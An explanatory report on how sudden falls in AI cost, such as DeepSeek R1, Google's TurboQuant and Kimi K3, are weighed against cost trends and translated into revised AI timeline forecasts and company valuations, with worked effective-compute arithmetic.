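# How AI timeline forecasts and company valuations are revised when AI suddenly gets cheaper or more efficient

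## What gets cheaper, who revises, and the episodes since January 2025

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and a company valuation is an estimate of what a business is worth. Both depend on what it costs to build and run AI models. Forecasters make assumptions about how much computing power a milestone will take and when someone will be able to afford it, while investors make assumptions about how many chips AI companies will buy and what those companies can charge their customers. A model that does the same work for much less money or computing power gives both groups reason to revisit their estimates. The best-known case is DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, records that shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips,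 fell 17 per cent one week later.

An efficiency gain is a fall in the computing power or money needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Several costs can fall, and press accounts often fail to distinguish between them.

### Costs, prices and open weights

Training cost is what a developer spends to build a model. Thousands of chips run for weeks while the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. This cost stays the same however many people use the model. Published figures seldom cover the full cost. DeepSeek's well-known figure of US$5.576 million was an estimate for the base model underneath R1, and it left out earlier research and trial runs, as Taboga points out. The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* gives the same figure, rounded to $6 million, as the cost of R1 itself.

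Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model each time someone uses it. When an office worker asks a chatbot to shorten an email, chips in a data centre work for a few seconds, and the operator pays for the chip time, memory and electricity.

The price charged to users is a separate number. Software developers usually pay per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while ordinary customers often pay by the month. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists prices for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), of $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, or $12.60 to $112 a month by subscription. A low price may reflect cheap technology or a thin margin. Shwetank Kumar, chief scientist at the chip company EnCharge AI, told The National that DeepSeek deliberately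 sets its prices below what its American rivals need to charge. Taboga adds that public support for Chinese laboratories may also contribute, and doubts that anyone can separate it from engineering skill and commercial strategy with the information available.

Even a true price per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same job. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the test suite of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Taboga finds that running the whole suite cost only 29 per cent less with K3 than with Sol. Cost per task is a better measure of what a customer saves than price per token.

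Weights are a model's trained parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, though it often keeps its training data and methods private. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model without going through the developer. Any firm can also rent chips and sell access to the model, and this competition holds the price close to the cost of renting the chips. For a closed model, such as the Claude models of the American company Anthropic, the developer keeps the weights and sets the price.

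### Dates and share prices

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a milestone. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2030 and 80 per cent by the end of 2040, and leaves the other 20 per cent for later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median is the end of 2030, because the forecaster thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Headlines tend to give only the median, which can hide a revision. The forecaster could double the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 to 20 per cent without changing the median.

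A median forecast also means little unless readers know which milestone it refers to. Two forecasters with the same view of the future can publish dates years apart because one is forecasting a harder milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. Its Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

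A share price sums up the profits that investors expect a company to make in future. In the simplest textbook version,

P = E[π₁]/(1+r) + E[π₂]/(1+r)² + E[π₃]/(1+r)³ + …

where P is the price of a share, E[πₜ] is the profit per share that investors expect in year t, and r is the yearly return they demand for holding it. If they expect $10 a share every year for ever and demand 10 per cent, the share is worth $100. If news then persuades them that the figure will be $9, the share is worth $90 that same day, although the company has not yet lost a single sale. This is how a model release in Hangzhou can take a large sum off the value of a Californian chipmaker whose order book is full. Prices are harder to read than medians, however. Interest rates, wars and company results move them too, and no share price comes with an explanation.

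### Who revises, and what they publish

Modelling teams such as the AI Futures Project publish dates for milestones, which they calculate from assumptions about how fast computing power and software will improve. They change a date when they change an assumption. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus collect many people's predictions on one question and publish the median, which is updated as participants change their minds. Expert surveys collect date estimates from AI researchers, and the results describe opinion only in the weeks when the questionnaire was open.

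Individual forecasters also revise their predictions in public, sometimes quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* is by someone who works at the AI evaluation group METR and who made predictions for 2026 on 14 January that year. A month later, the writer judged the ones about software engineering much too conservative.

Company analysts, most of them at banks, publish profit forecasts and price targets, which are the share prices they expect, usually a year ahead. After the launch of GLM-5.2, JPMorgan raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu for 2026 to 2030 by between 7 and 16 per cent and changed its forecast for 2028 from a loss to a profit, according to The Indian Express' *What is GLM-5.2, China’s latest open-weight AI model turning heads*. Investors don't publish forecasts, but their trades move the share price as their expectations change. On the morning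 of 22 June 2026 Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 42 per cent, far more than JPMorgan had raised its revenue forecasts. JPMorgan and the investors could both be right, because the share price also reflects profits expected after 2030, and a small change in a company's long-run prospects can outweigh several years of revenue.

### The episodes

Most of the evidence on these revisions comes from six events since January 2025: four model releases, one new technique, and one measurement.

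- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers, at a small fraction of the price of OpenAI's comparable model.
- 24 March 2026: Google presents TurboQuant, a method that shrinks the working memory of a running model at least sixfold.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek releases a preview of V4, whose larger version costs $3.48 per million output tokens.
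- 13 June 2026: Zhipu gives subscribers GLM-5.2, and three days later it publishes the weights.
- 16 July 2026: Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, a very large model close to the best American ones.
- 5 November 2026: METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier pace.

People may act on an improvement long after it appears. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and Hadian, 2025) set out Google's method, with the algorithm and proofs, in April 2025. Shares in memory-chip makers fell eleven months later, after a post on Google's research blog, also titled *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), described the method and the company drew attention to it on X. Mint's *Semiconductor stocks sink as Google’s new AI tech threatens memory demand* reports falls of 4.8 per cent for Micron and 8.4 per cent for Sandisk on 26 March 2026. A price change like this reflects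 a burst of attention at least as much as new information. The lag was shorter for R1, with prices moving mainly between 24 and 27 January 2025, once download figures and outside analyses had circulated.

With Kimi K3, by contrast, investors reacted at once. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out on launch day that nobody outside Moonshot could yet inspect the model or run it on their own machines, because the company had promised the weights only for 27 July. For GLM-5.2, the gap between access and weights was only three days, by the dates in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). DeepSeek V4 contrasts with all of these because Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on the day it appeared, even though it was cheap and came from the company that had caused the 2025 fall.

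### Three kinds of news

Such an event can show a one-time fall in cost, a faster rate of progress, or an additional competitor. Each requires a different revision, and much of the confusion in early commentary comes from mistaking one for another.

TurboQuant is the clearest example of a one-time fall in cost. While a model works through a long text, it stores numbers about the text so far in what engineers call the key-value cache, which takes up a lot of expensive memory. TurboQuant first rotates each list of numbers at random, which spreads the values into a predictable pattern. It can then round every number coarsely by a standard rule, and it uses one extra bit per number to correct the bias from rounding. Zandieh and Mirrokni report that 3 bits per number were enough, with no retraining and no loss of accuracy on their tests. Zandieh and colleagues also prove that the error is within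 a factor of about 2.7 of the lowest any such method could achieve, which leaves little room for a second saving of the same size from this kind of compression.

Analysts expected a saving like this to affect memory and storage makers differently. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected no drop in demand for the fast memory that sits beside AI chips, while an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence expected lasting harm to makers of flash storage, according to Bloomberg's *AI Breakthrough From Google Exposes Divide in Memory Chip Stocks*. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley told clients that cheaper queries could raise demand for chips in the long run, because more people would use AI.

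The more distant a milestone is, the more its forecast date depends on whether AI has had a one-time efficiency gain or has started improving at a faster rate. Forecasters often work with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, the performance that current methods get from each unit of that power. If, for illustration, effective compute grows tenfold a year, a milestone that needs a thousand times today's level is three years away. A single discovery that triples software efficiency brings that milestone about six months closer, and does the same for a milestone six years away. If growth instead speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the nearer milestone moves from three years away to one and a half, and the farther one from six years to three.

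METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's own help with research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

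The interval understates how uncertain the number is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A one-time jump in AI progress and a lasting increase in its pace look alike at first. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, proposed two signs of a real acceleration: benchmark results that curve upwards, and rising prices for computing power, which would be expected if software were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that from Anthropic's public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at the model called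 Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. But he thinks this argument fails once METR's data on unreleased models are added to the chart.

An additional competitor changes who earns the profits from AI, but it need not change AI's cost or rate of progress. Taboga sees Kimi K3 as this kind of news, one more credible supplier at prices customers were already paying, and R1 as news about how cheaply anyone could produce AI. The distinction was easy to miss at the time. Axios opened its report on K3 with the promise of top performance "at a fraction of the cost", but noted further down that K3 was not the bargain people had come to expect from Chinese models. One release can also combine several kinds of news. DeepSeek V4 was both cheap and a rival to the American models, and if DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's chips, as The National reported, it was also evidence of a new competitor for Nvidia.

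The losses after K3 fit Taboga's reading, though other news also moved markets in the same days and he does not claim to have isolated the cause. Nvidia fell by less than 5 per cent, while Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3, fell by 35 per cent.

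## How large a surprise a cheaper model is

AI was already getting cheaper before DeepSeek R1, and anyone who knew this had allowed for some further fall. Only the part of a fall that people had not allowed for gives them a reason to revise. Suppose the cost of a given level of performance normally falls by a factor of g each year, and a new model reaches that level at 1/F of an earlier model's cost. The new model then delivers

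12 × ln F / ln g

months' worth of the usual decline. Subtracting the months between the two releases gives the surprise.

If costs normally fall tenfold a year, a model that arrives a year after its rival at a tenth of the cost is no surprise. If it arrives after only two months, it is ten months ahead of the trend. A cheaper model can still disappoint, since one that arrives after a year at a third of the cost is about six months behind the trend.

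F and g are both hard to measure. F depends on which two models one compares and whether one counts tokens or finished tasks. Published estimates of g range from below 2 to several hundred, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

### How fast costs normally fall

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks normally falls about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how the group calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to 13-fold over a year. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is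 crashing* points out that the group tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years.

In Roodman and Bye's own example, the price falls much faster than 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, compared with the roughly 47-fold fall expected at a rate of 13-fold a year.

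Most of the difference comes from the age of the performance level. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The 13-fold figure averages over new and old levels, while the GPQA example starts when the score was new and expensive. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers, until competition and better engineering bring the price down. But age doesn't explain all of the difference. If the rate slid evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, the cost would fall roughly 140-fold in the first 18 months. A single pair of models can differ greatly from the average, even the average for new levels.

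Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices on offer at the time, between April 2024 and November 2025, and fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark run) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Here β₂ measures how fast the cost changes among models with the same score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, there were only 13 data points and the interval was 0.7 to 32, so costs there may not have fallen.

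Gundlach and colleagues also divide the decline into hardware, competition and algorithms. They assume that competition already keeps the price of open-weight models close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models, so they attribute the remaining factor, about 1.2, to competition shrinking the margins on closed models. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3.2 for algorithms, a category that includes better architectures and better training data. The same steps for AIME give a similar figure for algorithms, 3.3, but a larger one for competition, 2.5.

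The agreement is uncertain, because the interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When the researchers counted every open-weight model, even those that earlier models had already beaten, the GPQA cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. They think developers of the beaten models were often aiming at something else, such as speed. Still, to judge how surprising a new model is, a forecaster who wants to know how fast software is improving should compare it with the factor of 3, while someone forecasting customers' bills should use the full factor of 5 to 12.

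*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is at the slow end of the estimates, with prices falling about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. The index tracks token prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI tracks the price of an answer from the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data for that test are too thin to overturn the 13-fold estimate. They cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and rely on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026.

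Zhu found that the prices of models already on sale hardly moved, and that nearly all the decline in the index came in months when new models entered the market. February and September 2025 account for half of the decline, and Zhu attributes 34 per cent of the February drop to R1. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. When prices fall in steps, a model that is exactly on trend over two years can still look like a sharp departure from the trend when it is released.

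These rates are all for a fixed level of performance, while the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running whichever model holds the record on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models are larger and reason at greater length. Training costs for frontier language models have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. According to the same article, Roodman (2026) cautions in *The plunging price of thought*, Epoch AI's full report, that developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so a cheap model's high score can overstate how well it performs on other tasks.

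### R1's price against the trend

Taboga records that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. That is a 27-fold difference, as is the gap between their input prices of $0.55 and $15. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a 27-fold fall takes about 15 months. R1 came out a little over four months after o1-preview, which Epoch AI dates to 12 September 2024, so the lower price arrived about 11 months earlier than that trend implies.

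The answer depends heavily on the assumed trend:

| Normal fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Months of trend in a 27-fold fall | R1's lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Low end of Gundlach and colleagues | 25 | 20 |
| 10-fold | Guido Appenzeller's estimate of November 2024 | 17 | 13 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average, in Roodman and Bye | 15 | 11 |
| 75-fold | Epoch AI's rate for newly reached scores | 9 | 5 |

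Nobody could have used the 13-fold rate in January 2025, because Epoch AI published it twenty months later. Its data also span R1's release, so R1 may have influenced the trend it is measured against here. Appenzeller, writing for the investment firm a16z, had already estimated that prices were falling tenfold a year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the price of matching GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Either rate puts R1 between 9 and 13 months ahead of the trend.

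A good argument for the 75-fold row is that R1 matched performance that was only four months old, and prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance. On that view, much of the gap between $60 and $2.19 was the ordinary end of a premium that OpenAI could charge while it had little competition in reasoning models. The size of the surprise also depends on which model R1 is compared with. In tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, R1 was about level with the full version of o1, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December 2024, only one month before R1. Assuming that version also cost $60 and prices fall 13-fold a year, the surprise grows to 14 months.

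Price per token also differs slightly from what Epoch AI measured. It includes a profit margin, which may have been large at OpenAI and small or negative at DeepSeek, and it leaves out how many tokens each model needs for an answer. At 13-fold a year, each factor of two takes about three months. If R1 used twice as many tokens as o1-preview to answer the same question, its lead shrinks from 11 months to 8. If half of OpenAI's price was also margin and DeepSeek had none, the lead in underlying cost falls to about 5 months.

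R1's price was ahead of the trend in every row of the table, but the size of the lead is uncertain by a factor of four, even before accounting for margins.

### What DeepSeek spent on training

The training figures attracted more attention than the price, and Taboga reports that market commentators attributed part of the fall in chip shares to them. DeepSeek put the cost of training the base model, V3, at $5.576 million. The reinforcement-learning stage, which turned V3 into a reasoning model by rewarding it for good answers, cost about $294,000 in computing, according to a later peer-reviewed account. The two stages total just under $5.9 million. The Stanford AI Index estimates the computing cost of training at $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

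Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out expenses including research, experiments, data and work on algorithms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. 404 Media said R1's true cost was almost certainly much higher than the published number, because DeepSeek had built on earlier American research as well as on V3.

These objections are correct, but some comparisons still hold. The Stanford figures are also estimates of computing cost, so $5.9 million and $79 million are roughly comparable, although DeepSeek reported its own number and outsiders estimated the others. The mistake is to compare the cost of a single training run with the billions that American companies spend in total. DeepSeek's stock of chips is the relevant evidence for its total spending. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports, without vouching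 for them, that the company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guesses that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If the reports were right, R1 was evidence that one run could be cheap, but not that a company could reach the frontier on $6 million.

The $294,000 figure should be interpreted even more carefully. In his January 2025 essay, written before the figure was public, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, already assumed that producing R1 from V3 had been very cheap. He thought this was because reinforcement learning of this kind was new, and companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. He expected them to increase spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. If he was right, R1's last stage cost little because it came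 early in the use of this method, and the next generation of reasoning models would not be cheap to train in the same way.

### Was DeepSeek on trend?

Amodei also made the best-known argument that the cost of training V3, the model he considered the real innovation, was no great surprise. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so a new model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He estimated that V3 was enough worse than Sonnet to halve the cost again, so it should have cost about an eighth of what Sonnet did.

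Amodei wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", without giving the exact number. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth as much, and DeepSeek was slightly behind the trend. If Sonnet cost $45 million, DeepSeek was exactly on trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess, and the result depends on it. The only published figure he gave was his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which left out hardware and some other efficiency gains. At that rate, and with his allowance for V3's lower quality, V3 should have cost about 30 per cent as much to train as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 actually cost around 19 per cent as much, which would put it roughly a year ahead of the trend. But later evidence favours Amodei's guess. Gundlach and colleagues measured a trend of 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year for open-weight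 models, combining hardware and algorithms. Their figure describes the cost of running models, not training them, but Amodei argues that improvements in one usually carry over to the other.

The allowance for quality is also open to challenge. It was Amodei's own judgement about a competitor's model, and he granted that the two models had different strengths. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend implies that it should cost about a quarter as much, and a fifth or a sixth would be slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since he runs a rival company and was arguing for export controls on chips, which are harder to defend if good engineering can substitute for chips.

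The Stanford estimates allow a check that uses none of Anthropic's numbers, but the result depends almost entirely on which model V3 is compared with. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and cost 14 times as much to train. If costs fell fourfold a year, the expected factor would be 11, so V3 was close to the trend, or a little ahead given that it was the better model. Llama 3.1-405B came out only five months before V3 and cost 30 times as much, while the expected factor would be less than 2. By that comparison, V3 looks about two years ahead of the trend. But Llama was an expensive design for its time because it used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, whereas V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion. Llama's cost therefore reflects how much Meta was willing to spend at least as much as what a model of that quality had to cost.

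The evidence supports a narrower version of Amodei's claim. Compared with an efficient American model, V3's training run probably had a cost near the trend or modestly ahead of it. R1's price was further ahead. He doesn't address that price directly in his argument, but he does say that several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models, and prices tend to fall quickly once a product has several possible suppliers. R1's price could be further ahead of the trend than V3's training cost if much of the 27-fold price gap was profit margin.

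Most investors had more reason to be surprised than Amodei did. He knew what Anthropic's models had cost and how quickly its engineers were finding savings. Most investors did not, so a development that was routine inside a leading AI company could be news to them. The news for Amodei was that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese. He later told ChinaTalk that this was a milestone, though he thought people had badly overreacted.

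### Kimi K3 and the cost of a finished task

By token price, Kimi K3 looked like a smaller version of the same story, at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's full test suite, which Taboga reports for both models and four others, gives a different impression:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
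| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Sol's tokens cost more than Opus 4.8's, but Sol cost less to run on the full suite. The same is true of Grok 4.5 compared with GLM-5.2. K3 used about twice the median number of tokens, which offset much of its price advantage.

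The Brooks Review's *How much intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026) estimates that K3 used about 48,000 output tokens per task and Sol 26,000, at a cost of $0.72 and $0.78 respectively. These figures are approximate because the author had to infer the number of tasks in the suite. They suggest that K3 saved its users hardly anything on output, and that most of the 29 per cent saving on the whole suite came from cheaper input. The prices also don't reflect speed. K3 produced 33 tokens a second against Sol's 69, so with nearly twice as many tokens to write, it would take almost four times as long to do the same task.

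By the same calculation used for R1, K3's cost was a very small surprise. Its token price was half of Sol's, which equals about three months of a 13-fold yearly trend, compared with 15 months for R1's price. K3's suite cost was lower than Sol's by a factor of 1.4, or about seven weeks of the trend. That figure would be smaller still after subtracting the time between the two releases and allowing for K3's slightly lower score.

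A model can also cost more to use than its predecessor despite a price cut. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it made a 75 per cent cut to its fee for storing text that a user expects to send again. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for Fable 5, because the new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

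## How compute-based models turn an efficiency gain into an earlier date

Timeline models have no entry for the price of a token or the cost of a finished task. In a compute-based model, the forecaster estimates how much computing power a milestone needs and when a developer will have that much. A cheaper AI model changes the date only if it changes one of those two estimates. The forecaster works in four steps:

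1. Choose a milestone, such as Automated Coder.
2. Estimate the effective compute needed to reach it.
3. Project how fast physical computing power and software efficiency will grow.
4. Find the date when the two, multiplied together, reach the requirement.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI with projections of algorithmic progress, investment in training, and the supply and cost of computing power. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

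### Effective compute

Effective compute puts bigger budgets and better methods on a single scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its researchers then find a method that reaches the same ability with a third as many. With the new method, 10²⁵ operations are worth what 3 × 10²⁵ were worth before. In symbols,

E = C × S

where E is effective compute, C is the physical compute used in training, and S is software efficiency, the number of times less compute today's methods need than those of some reference year to produce an equally able model. If C grows c-fold a year and S grows s-fold, E grows G-fold, where G = c × s. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in software efficiency, for example, make 12-fold growth in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the recent growth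 of effective training compute at about 10-fold a year.

Software efficiency is the less certain of the two factors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of yearly gains whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Researchers have few data points to fit because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. The author also thinks much of the gain came from better training data, which counts as software here because it lets a company train an equally capable model with less compute.

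### From the brain to benchmarks

Nobody has yet built the system in the second step, so forecasters have to estimate its compute requirement from something else. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

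Tom Davidson also started from the brain but added feedback. His takeoff model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* covers, divides AI research into many separate tasks. He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and software efficiency grows faster. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and that newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

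Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar core but also covers investment, automation and economic growth. With its median settings it gives 2034.

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 uses a benchmark instead of the brain as its reference point. METR measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extrapolate this horizon and decide how long it would have to be for an Automated Coder. This is hard to judge, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wasn't sure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The forecasters expect the trend to steepen because they argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon. If the horizon grows at a steady exponential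 rate instead, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder is five years later.

Because of these weaknesses, the group added two other ways of setting the requirement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The other method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company.

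All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already held, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

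### How AI research feeds back into the model

Most of the AI Futures Model describes how a company improves its software. Research depends on coding labour from both people and AI, chips for running experiments, and "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Better research raises software efficiency, so the company gets more effective compute from its chips. Its next model is then better at programming and judging experiments, which speeds up research again.

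The AI Futures Project divides the process into three stages. In the first, which ends when the Automated Coder arrives, AI mainly takes over programming. In the second, which ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. The speed of this stage depends partly on how short the company is of chips for experiments. In the third, people no longer matter to the research, and progress depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get.

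In this last stage, smarter AI finds better ideas, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. Researchers often summarise the balance with a number, r, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without any new chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which leaves open whether progress would keep accelerating. The AI Futures Project instead tests what would happen if only AI's research taste improved. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would then take 20 per cent longer than the one before, but in 38 per cent of the simulations the doublings get faster.

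### What an efficiency gain saves

Feedback makes the full model hard to follow by hand, but a version with steady growth already shows how an efficiency gain moves a date. If a milestone needs N times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows G-fold a year, the wait in years is

T = ln N / ln G

With 10,000-fold still to go and 12-fold yearly growth, T is 9.21 divided by 2.48, or 3.7 years.

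Now suppose researchers discover, once, a way to get g times as much out of every chip. The remaining factor falls from N to N/g. Since ln(N/g) is ln N − ln g, the wait shortens by

ln g / ln G

A threefold gain saves 0.44 years, or about 5 months. N cancels out of the formula, so the saving is the same for near and distant milestones.

A lasting change in the growth rate, from G to a higher rate H, works differently. The wait becomes ln N / ln H, and the saving is

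ln N × (1/ln G − 1/ln H)

If growth rises from 12-fold to 20-fold a year, the wait falls from 3.7 years to 3.1, a saving of about 8 months. The change removes 17 per cent of the wait however long the wait is, so distant milestones move the most:

| Effective compute still needed | Wait at 12-fold a year | Saved by a one-time threefold gain | Saved by growth of 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.9 years | 5 months | 4 months |
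| 10,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5 months | 8 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.6 years | 5 months | 11 months |

If a milestone requires less than about 600 times current effective compute, the single discovery brings it forward by more than the permanent acceleration does. A temporary acceleration has the same effect as a single discovery. One year of 20-fold growth followed by a return to 12-fold leaves effective compute 1.7 times higher than it would have been, which brings the milestone forward by two and a half months.

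The same arithmetic shows why forecasters cared so much whether METR had found a lasting speed-up at Anthropic. In the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model, a general capability score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace applied to the whole field and lasted, it would cut a 3.7-year wait to just under two years. If it lasted only a year, it would save 11 months. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, would still save about a year if the change lasted.

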